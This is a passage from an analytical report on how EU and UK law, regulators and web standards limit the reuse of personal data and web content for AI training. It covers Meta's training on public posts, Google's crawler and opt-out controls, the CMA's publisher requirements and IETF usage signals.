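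The Digital Markets Act turned part of this reasoning into a fixed rule for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services or from third parties, or use such data across separate services, unless it has offered the user a specific choice and the user has consented. It cannot rely on a contract or legitimate interests instead. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. A breach is much easier to establish under this rule because no one has to weigh five factors.

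Meta responded with what became known as "pay or consent". From November 2023, European users of Facebook and Instagram could either agree to the combination of their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee for a version without advertisements. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because, from March to November 2024, it had not offered an otherwise equivalent version that used less personal data. The Court's remark about an appropriate fee did not settle the matter because the Commission was applying a different law, under which a paid subscription was not the required alternative. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. In Britain, the CMA has since used competition law to impose a similar kind of remedy, requiring Google to separate some uses of web pages.

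### Training on public posts without consent

Asking for consent is rarely practical for a developer that trains on billions of pages, because it has no contact with most of the people who appear in them. Developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 sets out how data protection authorities should assess that claim.

The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, precise and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant or a fraud detection system can qualify. The processing must then be necessary, which it is not if the developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data. In any case, the authorities should look closely at the amount of personal data used. Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. Relevant factors include whether these people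 made the data public themselves, have any relationship with the developer, and know that the data is online.

If the balancing test goes against the developer, additional safeguards can change the result. The EDPB suggests leaving out websites that object to scraping, for example through robots.txt. Such a file cannot stop a crawler, but it may have some legal weight because a developer that ignored it would find it harder to show that its interests prevail. That weight is modest, since the EDPB presents the measure as one option among many, and it protects the people named on a page only if the website's owner objects.

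The opinion also considers what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully. An authority may order the developer to correct the breach and, in a serious case, to erase the training data or the model, as American regulators have also done. If the model is anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The owner of a model trained in breach of purpose limitation can therefore lawfully keep using it if it meets this standard.

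On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on the public posts of adult users in Europe. Meta had announced that the training would begin on 27 May, and a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had sought an injunction. The court accepted AI training as a legitimate interest and found that Meta could not pursue it equally well by milder means, because it could not reliably anonymise such large amounts of data. In weighing Meta's interest against those of users, the judges emphasised that Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and had given users the chance to object or make their posts private.

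The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, although the training data came from both Facebook and Instagram. In its view, Meta was not combining data within the meaning of Article 5(2), because it did not link any particular user's data across the two services. This reading is open to dispute, because training mixes posts from both services into one set of parameters and the article does not mention profiles of individuals. The judges acknowledged that there was no case law on the point and that they had not been able to consult the Commission in urgent proceedings.

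The ruling depended heavily on the available controls. The option to object counted in Meta's favour, but it required users to hear about the plan and act in time. People who appear in someone else's post had less chance to do either. The Irish authority, which supervises most large American technology companies in Europe, had raised concerns with Meta before the launch. In April 2026 one of its commissioners said it could review whether developers were applying the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). Regulators thus accept legitimate interests as a possible basis for training but may still reject a particular developer's assessment.

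### Naming a purpose for a general-purpose model

Developers have a more basic objection to purpose limitation. A general-purpose model can translate a contract, write code or comfort a lonely person, and its developer doesn't know before training which of these its customers will want. The developer therefore can't truthfully state a purpose if that means the model's eventual use. Accepting "machine learning" as the purpose would make the requirement empty, because the phrase describes a method. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that a reference to model training can satisfy Article 5(1)(b) on its own, since it doesn't let people foresee what will happen to their data.

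The regulators reply that a developer knows more than this argument suggests. In the EDPB's view, some of the context should be clear at an early stage. The developer can describe the type of model and its expected functions, and can state whether it intends to use the model internally or sell it, and whether mainly for research or for profit. CNIL similarly requires developers to name the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities, and recommends that they also identify the riskiest capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design. If a developer has one use in mind, CNIL accepts that use as the purpose. For example, an organisation that collects photographs of passengers to train a system for measuring how crowded trains are has specified its purpose well enough.

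Listing a language model's capabilities answers the claim that naming a purpose is impossible, but it still leaves the model open to almost any use. The list does more to restrict what the developer may do with the training data. A company that collected posts to develop a language model is not allowed to search them for people likely to fall behind on their loans. CNIL also expects whoever puts the model into service to define a purpose for that particular use. Purpose limitation can therefore still apply to the collection and to each deployment. It is weakest for the model itself, which carries traces of the collected data into each deployment.

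### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postponed deadlines under the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

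The most disputed provision, Article 88bis in the Council's text, would amend the GDPR to state that developers and operators of AI may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German website about AI, describes the conditions. The balancing test would still apply, as it is part of that legal basis. People could object to any processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if it was included incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

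The campaign group noyb interprets the same article very differently. In *AI*, a statement of 23 October 2026, its founder Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including old chats, because the law would assume that their interests prevail. It adds that the promised safeguards already apply.

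The point about the safeguards is largely fair, and a company in court would certainly cite the new article as a sign of where the legislature thinks the balance lies. But if the balancing test still applies, noyb goes too far in calling the result "automatically lawful". A legal basis is also separate from a compatible purpose, so the broadband company could use Article 88bis to justify its interest in training on old chats and might still fail the Article 6(4) test.

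The dispute over the definition of research may therefore matter more for purpose limitation than Article 88bis does. The Commission's original proposal would treat reuse for research as compatible regardless of the factors in Article 6(4). It would also define research to include technological development, commercial or not, provided the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. If training a commercial model met that definition, a developer would have both a legal basis and a compatible purpose, which would remove most of the present restriction on reuse.

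Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether developing and testing AI can count as scientific research, and have proposed amendments on both sides, according to Wyber (2026) in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla follows the OECD's broad concept of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit research to independent work in the public interest. Wyber writes on behalf of libraries and universities, which want a clear definition for their own sake and worry that it will exclude AI research. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, Science Europe asks the negotiators to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation. That would help universities with basic research, and a company's work would not qualify merely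 because it produced something new.

The Council's text would also limit where purpose limitation applies. It leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, but under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data when held by a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. The GDPR would not restrict the purposes for which that party could use the data. The protection would return if the party passed the data to someone who could identify those people. People would therefore depend on the recipient really being unable to identify them, which is hard to guarantee when chats mention a street, an illness and a date.

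On cookies, by contrast, the Council ties an exemption closely to a purpose. A website could measure its own audience without asking for consent, but only if it kept the results anonymous and aggregated, did not link them with other data or share them with third parties, and used them for nothing else. An analytics company that also used the measurements for its own purposes would still need consent. A site that asks for consent would have to let visitors refuse with one click and, if they refuse, wait four months before asking again for the same purpose.

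### Britain's list of compatible uses

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 8A of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now sets out the rules on compatibility. It keeps the existing factors but adds a list of uses that count as compatible without any assessment. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, these include research, public archives, statistics, crime prevention, the protection of vulnerable people and tax collection. A minister can extend part of the list by regulation.

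The list doesn't specifically include training a commercial model. The broadband company would have to go through the same factors in Britain as in France, unless its project counted as research. The British definition covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not, so the company could at least argue that its project qualifies. The regulator and the courts will largely decide that question in Britain, while the European Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the EU's answer.

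The British text is stricter on consent. A company that collected data on the basis of consent generally needs new consent to use it for a new purpose. It may proceed without new consent to comply with the data protection principles themselves, or for some of the listed public purposes if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask again. Research is not an exception. This gives people who consented to one use good protection against another, but it also gives companies a reason to choose a different legal basis from the start.

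Kennedys, a law firm, describes the result as a two-tier model that offers more certainty for the listed uses but raises concerns about how much a minister may add to the list. For those uses, a police force or a tax office no longer has to guess how a court would weigh the factors. But individual circumstances count for less, because a listed use is treated as compatible even when the person had good reason not to expect it.

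### Whether companies comply

These rulings establish what companies must do, and they are most reliable where the violation is visible. The French authority could examine how Google obtained consent by creating an account and reading the documents presented. The Commission could see from Meta's screens that the company offered no free version that used less personal data. Bundling has to happen in front of the user, so a regulator can find it without access to the company's systems.

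Repurposing is hard for courts and regulators to observe. The Cologne court decided in urgent proceedings, before the training had begun, and had to rely largely on Meta's account of how it would filter and process the posts. Its judgment is evidence that the plan was lawful as described, but not that Meta later followed it. Digi kept a third of a million people's data in a test database for well over a year after the database's purpose had ended. The authority found out only because a hacker told the company, which then reported itself.

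## Testimony and findings on Google's search crawler

Much of what outsiders know about how Google uses the pages Googlebot collects comes from two proceedings in which Google had to answer questions about its own systems. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and in spring 2025 it heard evidence on how to restore competition. In Britain, the CMA obtained internal documents and figures from Google before imposing rules on it in June 2026. Both proceedings concerned competition rather than data protection, so they also covered pages that fall outside the GDPR because they contain no personal data, such as articles on lawn care.

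### What each control stops

A single copy of an article can serve the five uses listed in the table below. The AI features within search are AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear with the listings, and AI Mode, which lets people converse with the search engine. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has over one billion.

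One control, the "noindex" tag, removes a page from Google's index altogether, which is no help to a publisher that wants readers from search. The other three work as follows:

| Use of the page | "nosnippet" tag | Google-Extended | Search generative AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing | Removes the description | No effect | No effect |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
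| Grounding in Gemini apps and Vertex AI | No stated effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Training future Gemini models | No stated effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Training the models that write answers in search | No stated effect | Stops new training | No effect |

The Search generative AI control is a switch in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, that lets them exclude a site from the AI features in Google's search. Google began testing it with some British sites in June 2026. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a note from Google that the switch had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August. An owner can set it for a whole site or for one section, and a section follows the setting of the level above unless the owner changes it. A change generally takes a few days to take effect. An excluded site gets no links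 or visits from the AI features, but Google may still use its pages to help search understand the language of queries and other pages.

The lawn-care publisher can appear in AI Overviews without contributing to future training if it disallows Google-Extended and leaves the switch alone. It can't accept AI Overviews and refuse AI Mode, because the switch covers both. It also can't let the Gemini assistant use its articles in answers while refusing to let Google train on them, because Google-Extended controls both uses.

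### Training in search after an opt-out

The bottom row of the table would have looked different in May 2025, when Eli Collins, a vice-president at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, testified in the American trial. According to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a Justice Department lawyer asked him whether Google's search organisation, once the Gemini model moved there, could train on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins confirmed that it could, "for use in search".

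The lawyer then produced an internal document from August 2024. It recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of an initial 160 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, because publishers had opted out. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed half the tokens, and Collins said they had.

Bloomberg does not name the data set, and 160 billion tokens is small next to the trillions used to train large models, so the document probably describes one collection among many. The share of publishers that opted out could also differ from half, since a few large news archives could account for much of the total. Still, the figure is good evidence that Google-Extended had a real effect inside DeepMind, because Google gave up a great deal of text to follow it.

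Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reports testimony that the Google-Extended control covered DeepMind's work, but that other parts of the company could train the models further for their own products. In practice, a publisher that disallowed Google-Extended was refusing one division, and another could still use the same text for much the same purpose, even though the publisher might reasonably have thought it was refusing that use across the company.

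Collins confirmed that the search organisation could train on this material, but did not confirm that it had. However, when discussing content withheld through Google-Extended, Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content from its search models. This suggests that at least some of the withheld content had been used to train them.

The August 2024 document also listed YouTube videos and records of what people do during a Google Search session as possible additions to Google's AI models. In another document, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wondered how much a model would improve if Google trained it on search data, including rankings. Collins did not know of any model trained that way.

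### The choice Google rejected

Other trial documents showed that Google had considered giving publishers more choice. Tobitt (2025), in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, reports that one option would have let a site refuse AI grounding and still appear in search results. Google called this a "hard red line", partly because AI search was "evolving into a space for monetisation". In the same document, according to NDTV's *Google decided against offering publishers options in AI search*, Google also objected that choice would make training AI models in search too complicated. The search product manager who wrote the document recommended that Google "silently update" its practice with "no public announcement".

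Google deliberately bundled consent, since it knew of a way to separate the uses but decided that publishers who wanted to appear in search must also supply the AI features. Its later conduct suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle, at least for grounding. Google told the CMA that a new control over search's AI features would involve "massive complexity", but in March 2026 it announced that it was developing one, and it began testing it in June.

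In the American case, the Justice Department and a group of states asked Mehta for remedies for publishers, including an opt-out from AI uses. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) argued that these remedies would strengthen publishers and help Google's rivals get the data they needed. The filing gave them only about a page, since the case was mainly about the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta did not order the opt-out in his remedies decision of September 2025, so Google did not have to change the practice that the testimony had made public.

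### Why publishers keep admitting Googlebot

A publisher can block Googlebot with two lines in robots.txt, but the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) rejected the view that publishers who dislike Google's terms are therefore free to leave. It concluded that they have no realistic option but to admit the crawler. Among 13 news and press publishers that supplied data, Google accounted for 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher estimated internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year.

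The older controls did not give publishers a practical way to opt out either. Google's own research found that a site got 45% less traffic when its listing was stripped of most of its detail, roughly as "nosnippet" does. The figure warrants some caution because Google published it in 2019 while campaigning against a European copyright law, when a large loss suited its argument, and because it predates AI answers in search. But even a loss half that size would deter most publishers that depend on advertising.

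Their behaviour fits this account. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, offers its customers a tool for blocking AI crawlers. Palmieri and Hufnagel report in *Google's AI advantage* that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many of these sites blocked crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Googlebot and Bingbot collect pages both for AI and for search engines that send visitors to the sites.

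Palmieri and Hufnagel, who write for Cloudflare, also compared how much of the web each crawler reaches. In a sample of addresses on Cloudflare's network over two months, Googlebot fetched about 8% of the different pages. That was 1.7 times as many as ClaudeBot, 1.8 times as many as GPTBot, 3.3 times as many as Bingbot and 167 times as many as the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company. They say Google leads because publishers dare not refuse it.

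The data support the claim that Google's crawler reaches more pages than the others, but its combined use for search and AI doesn't fully explain the lead. Bingbot also serves both purposes, yet it reached fewer pages than two crawlers that bring sites little search traffic. A crawler's reach therefore depends on both which sites allow it and how much its operator chooses to fetch. The comparison may also understate the total collected by companies that use several crawlers, because it compares each of those crawlers separately with Google's main one. Cloudflare also has an interest in the outcome, because separate crawlers would make blocking tools more useful to sites.

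### What the British requirement adds

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules of conduct in advance, without having to prove that Google has broken the law. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 3 June 2026, contains the binding text. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026, and it runs until October 2030.

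Google must give publishers effective controls over training and grounding, in search and in its other services. For grounding in search, the controls must work for a single directory of a site and, from 3 March 2027, for a single page. Google had resisted page-level controls, arguing that they would require constant recrawling and give users a fragmented experience, but it later confirmed that it could build them in nine months. The CMA saw no evidence that they would increase crawling.

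Page-level control is useful because most publishers have some content that they need to keep in AI Overviews. A newspaper may need its football results to appear there, because readers look for them there, but want its investigations left out. If it can only choose for the whole site, it will probably leave everything in. The CMA expects finer control to lead more publishers to opt out, which would give Google a stronger reason to offer them something in return.

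The January draft covered grounding in search but not the training of search's AI models. Publishers objected that Google could get around an opt-out by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected material. An article kept out of grounding could then still shape answers through the model's parameters. The CMA accepted this objection and added training, including fine-tuning. Google now advises publishers to use Google-Extended to limit the training of search's AI models. This advice matches the new rule and reverses the position Collins gave in testimony.

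Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of models used "exclusively" to generate answers in search. It also said that some models that generate answers have other uses, such as ranking, and warned that it would judge a page's relevance less accurately if it could not train on the page. The binding text covers models that generate answers but omits the word "exclusively", so Google and the CMA may disagree about whether an opt-out applies to a model that both ranks pages and writes answers.

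The requirement also forbids Google to punish a publisher for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain that Google may not use ranking signals designed to push such a publisher down the ordinary results, or change its listings so that fewer people click on them. A site that opts out should also keep its descriptions, which it would have lost by using "nosnippet". However, the ban depends on intent. The CMA accepts that opt-outs may have indirect effects on ranking that Google cannot fully control, so a publisher whose position falls would have to show that the fall was deliberate, and only Google holds the records that could settle this.

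Publishers also need to know what they would lose by opting out, and Google has to supply the figures. The CMA expects to see how often a site appears in AI answers, how often people click through to it, and the ratio between the two. The reports that Google released worldwide in August showed appearances by page, country, device and date, but Schwartz notes that they contained no click data. A publisher whose site appeared 100,000 times a month could not tell from them whether AI Overviews had sent it 5,000 readers or 50. Before these reports existed, publishers could not lawfully count their own appearances, because Google's terms of service forbid automated copying of its results.

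### What the requirement leaves out

Opting out now keeps a publisher's articles, old and new, out of future training, but Google does not have to remove anything from a model it has already trained. This may be the most important limit for a publisher with a large archive, because Googlebot has had years to copy the archive.

Many publishers asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, and several wanted to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA agreed that more controls within search could work but doubted they were necessary, and worried that a complicated menu would make it harder for publishers to choose well. That concern is reasonable for a small site without technical staff but less convincing for a national newspaper, which could use detailed settings while others kept the defaults.

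The requirement covers only pages that Google collects with its search crawlers. Google may not get round an opt-out by, for example, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But it may take the same article from an open-source data set if the compiler obtained it legally. Publishers replied that the legality of many such data sets is disputed. The CMA's reasoning makes sense in competition law, because anyone can use an open data set and Google's power in search gives it no advantage there. As purpose binding, though, the rule leaves a large gap, because the restriction depends on how Google obtained the text. For its opt-out to work, the lawn-care publisher would also have to block every crawler that feeds a public data set.

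Some publishers objected to having to opt out at all. They argued that they had let Google crawl their sites only to display and link to their work in search results, so any other use should require their explicit consent. This argument resembles the purpose limitation principle, applied to articles instead of personal data. The CMA left the question to the British government's separate work on AI and copyright, so every site remains included unless its owner opts out.

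Owners may also decide that they cannot risk opting out, because AI Overviews take up the most prominent part of the results page and a publisher that leaves gives the space to its competitors. The CMA acknowledged this concern and said it might propose further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value. Google may promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate agreements with publishers about their use of the controls. Those negotiations could lead to payment for content, which the CMA would welcome, or to deals that only large publishers can get.

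### Would separate crawlers enforce more?

Cloudflare and many publishers told the CMA that the right remedy was separate crawlers, one for search and others for AI, rather than better controls. Palmieri and Hufnagel, responding to the January draft, argued that separation would let publishers enforce their own choices. Robots.txt relies on a crawler's cooperation, but a website can also use a firewall to refuse requests from a named crawler. With separate crawlers, a publisher could admit the one for search and block those for AI.

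But the search crawler would still copy the whole article, and Google could pass the copy to the team that trains its models. The CMA had noted in January that separation would need further rules to keep Google from recombining the data. In its final decision, it found the two remedies comparably effective because both would require someone to monitor what Google does internally.

Suppose the lawn-care site has refused all AI uses, through either a setting or a blocked crawler. If AI Overviews still link to it, the owner can see the breach on the screen. If an answer merely resembles one of its articles, the owner can prove little. Google warns that text drawn from other sites "may appear similar to yours". If Google trains a model on the article, the owner will probably never know. Separate crawlers would show the owner when Google came to collect pages for AI, which the CMA considered useful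 but unnecessary.

Separating the crawlers could do more if the storage behind them were separated too. Google's estimate of over £150 million a year included a second index, separate data pipelines, and access rules limiting which products could read each index. Some respondents complained that this assumed needless duplication, but these measures would make it difficult for Google to break its promise and easier for an auditor to detect a breach. Two crawlers that filled one shared store would cost much less but would hardly constrain Google beyond that promise.

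Google called separation an extreme structural remedy. It estimated that separation would cost websites and the companies that host them hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and that it would also have to retrain its models. It described its figures as directional only. The CMA roughly calculated that websites would pay at least £25–50 million a year to send the additional data. It assumed 30% more crawling because OpenAI's crawlers were running at about that share of Googlebot's activity. The amount is very little per site when spread over an index of hundreds of billions of pages, and two large newspaper groups said they would hardly notice it.

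Palmieri and Hufnagel reply that sites that blocked the AI crawler would save traffic, and that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers. The traffic argument is sound for publishers that would refuse AI uses, but those that wanted both search and AI would receive two visits when one would be enough. The CMA gave little weight to the existence of the other crawlers because they are far smaller than Googlebot. Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to the web in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for the rest of Google's crawlers together.

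On cost, the CMA probably reached the right answer. Its finding of equal effectiveness depends on how well it monitors Google, and the final decision is weaker on monitoring than the draft. In January the CMA proposed an outside audit, with tests to catch opted-out content appearing where it should not. Google objected that this would be inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA dropped the initial audit. Google must instead submit a plan, followed by reports every six months for the first year and then annually if the CMA is satisfied. In the reports, Google must explain how it checks that the controls work and state how many publishers use them. The CMA can still order an independent review if it has concerns. Besides Google's reports, it can use what publishers tell it and its own powers to demand information.

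### The objection about free-riding

Google also opposed a narrower separation that would let publishers refuse training but accept grounding in services outside search. It argued that publishers would free-ride by taking the visitors that AI answers send them while refusing to contribute to the training that makes those answers possible.

Google's objection has some merit. The 80 billion missing tokens suggest that many publishers, or a few very large ones, would refuse training, and if everyone did, Google would have less text to learn from. But a publisher that accepts grounding supplies the facts in the answer in return for the visitors it gets. Google can also pay for training text, as the CMA pointed out when it considered how opt-outs might affect quality. And Google has already accepted grounding without training in search, where a site can disallow Google-Extended and stay in AI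 Overviews. It has so far avoided this in Gemini, where the CMA saw no need to require it.

### The European case

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation (case AT.40983) into Google's use of online content for AI in December 2025. Unlike the CMA, the Commission must show that Google abused its market power before it can impose a remedy, but it can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

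The investigation now covers the same controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the new switch, with answers due by 28 August. Publishers had little experience of the switch, as it did not reach every site until three days after that deadline. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that in October the groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. The case was still open at the end of October. If the Commission finds that an opt-out does not remedy the abuse, it could order a stronger measure than Britain has, and the dispute over separate crawlers would start again.

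### What only Google's records can show

In 2024, an outside observer would have seen Googlebot make the same requests whether or not a site had disallowed Google-Extended. Server logs could not have shown that DeepMind then discarded half of a data set, or that the search organisation was free to use what DeepMind had discarded. A lawyer brought out those facts using an internal document and a witness's sworn testimony. Outside measurement can establish whether crawlers obey robots.txt and what a site loses by blocking them, but the restriction that mattered here was on which departments within one company could use the data.

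Compelled disclosure can also reveal what a company knew and intended. Publishers could see that they had no way to leave AI Overviews without harming their search listings, but only disclosure showed that Google had considered offering one and refused, partly for commercial reasons. This helps a regulator choose a remedy, because a company that is unable to separate two uses needs time to engineer a solution, while one that is unwilling needs to be ordered to separate them.

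The method also has serious gaps. Lawyers ask about what helps their case, so the trial produced one figure for one data set and no account of how Google handled the rest. The news was also late, coming more than eight months after the date on the document. The public also sees only part of what a regulator sees. Google gave the CMA the results of a randomised experiment on how much AI Overviews reduce clicks to publishers' sites, which is better evidence than any outsider could produce. The CMA published the finding that clicks fall but removed the percentage.

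## Field measurements of crawlers and usage signals

Outsiders cannot inspect Google's records, but any website operator can see which crawlers visit the site. How much the operator can learn about a visit's purpose depends on how the crawling company separates its uses of the pages. The company can run a separate crawler for each use, or it can fetch each page once and follow a usage signal, a machine-readable statement of what the site permits.

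### A crawler for each use

OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot collects them for search in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question requires it. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. The lawn-care publisher can block GPTBot and ClaudeBot in its crawler rules, allow the other four, and still appear in both companies' answers. If GPTBot fetches pages anyway, its name will appear in the publisher's log.

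The publisher has to know the crawlers' names, however. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 AI-related names from 16 organisations. A new crawler is subject to the site's default until the publisher hears of it. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's crawlers faced the most restrictions, which suggests that publishers block the names they know.

Material can also pass from one use to another after a page is fetched. OpenAI says it does not directly train on pages fetched by ChatGPT-User, but the text of such a page can become part of a conversation. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that trains on its users' conversations may then also train on that text. They add that a site owner cannot verify the promise that search crawlers' copies are not used for training.

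### A shared vocabulary of uses

Usage signals avoid repeated crawling, but they only work if sites and companies agree on what each use means. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, started a working group called AI Preferences for this purpose in early 2025. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the effort partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences.

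The working group's current vocabulary, set out in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines three categories by their results rather than by how a system works internally. "AI training" means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means giving content to such a model as input, including for grounding, unless the user supplied the content directly. "Search" means using content in an application that mainly selects items and directs people to them. Search results must link to the source, and summaries don't count as search. A site can allow or disallow each category or leave it unstated. If two statements conflict, the one that disallows the use applies.

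Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose two ways for a website to state its preferences about how AI systems use its content. A web server can send a Content-Usage header, a line sent with the page, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". The site can also put that line in robots.txt, for the whole site or for one directory. The Allow and Disallow lines in robots.txt still determine whether a crawler may fetch a page, and the Content-Usage line applies to what the crawler's operator does with the copy.

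A crawler with its own group in robots.txt ignores the group under the asterisk, so a publisher who states a preference under the asterisk and has a separate group for Googlebot would have to repeat the preference in Googlebot's group. If the publisher later changes the preference, the change applies only to copies the crawler fetches after reading the new robots.txt.

### Why agreement was slow

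The categories in the IETF draft kept changing. The July 2025 version had five, including one for automated processing in general. By December, Keller and Thomson had reduced them to two: search and the production of foundation models (large models suited to many tasks). The August 2026 version still had two, with a new definition of training, and the September version restored the AI use category.

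Part of the dispute was over whether a site should be able to refuse every automated use at once. Some participants thought this was a coherent wish. Others objected that it would rule out valuable uses nobody had thought of yet. Scientists make the same argument against narrow purposes for research data.

Search was harder to define because search engines train models to rank pages. A site that refused all AI training but wanted to appear in search would be making incompatible requests. The draft resolves this by letting the search category override the others. A site that allows search also allows the training of models used only for search, even if it refuses other AI training. The refusal would still apply to a model that both ranks pages and writes AI answers. The draft is clearer than the British requirement, which leaves room for dispute about such models.

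Grounding is still contested, including whether a user who gives a chatbot a link has "directly" provided the page behind it. Participants have also disagreed about when a company may ignore a preference. In December 2025 Keller and Thomson gave examples of good reasons to do so, such as producing captions for people with disabilities. The September version drops the examples and leaves the choice to the recipient, and it carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

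The IETF group's page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, listed the proposal for the header and the robots.txt rule as expired in July 2026. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* found in August that the proposal was used only in its authors' own demonstrations.

### The October 2026 training token

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much narrower proposal to the working group. It covers only AI training, as defined in the vocabulary, and needs no new kind of line in robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group whose token, "__usage_ai-training", names a use instead of a crawler. Avoiding a new kind of line has a practical advantage. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards lines it does not recognise, which would include Content-Usage.

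The lawn-care publisher's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line opens a group for every crawler without its own group. The second line is a request that those crawlers stay out of the subscribers' pages, though they may fetch everything else. The next two lines are a request that GPTBot fetch nothing. All four lines concern access, and a breach of any of them would show in the server log.

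The fifth line opens the new group. No crawler uses that name, so the group doesn't affect who may fetch what. The "Disallow" below it expresses a preference against training on any page of the site, and the last line makes an exception for the press kit, because the longest matching path takes precedence. Googlebot would continue to fetch the lawn-care articles, and Google would be expected to leave them out of training.

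Rules in the asterisk group never apply to the new token, so a site that disallows every crawler under the asterisk has still expressed no preference about training. In this file, the publisher allows AI companies to train on the press kit but bars GPTBot from fetching it, so OpenAI would have to get it some other way.

### What the companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support for the AI training opt-out token on the same day (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had already begun to implement it. As of early December, none of these companies has said that it follows the token.

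| Company | When it will follow the token | What a refusal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, plus grounding in Gemini apps and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its foundation models |
| Anthropic | No date given | Training, as the draft defines it |

Google's wider coverage comes from its existing control, Google-Extended. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a statement that Google plans to treat a refusal under the new token as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site mentions Google-Extended. A publisher that uses the token to refuse training will therefore also be left out of grounded answers in the Gemini assistant, unless it explicitly allows Google-Extended, which means accepting training. A usage signal can thus bundle uses just as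 a crawler can, since Google applies one refusal to both training and AI use, which the vocabulary treats as separate categories.

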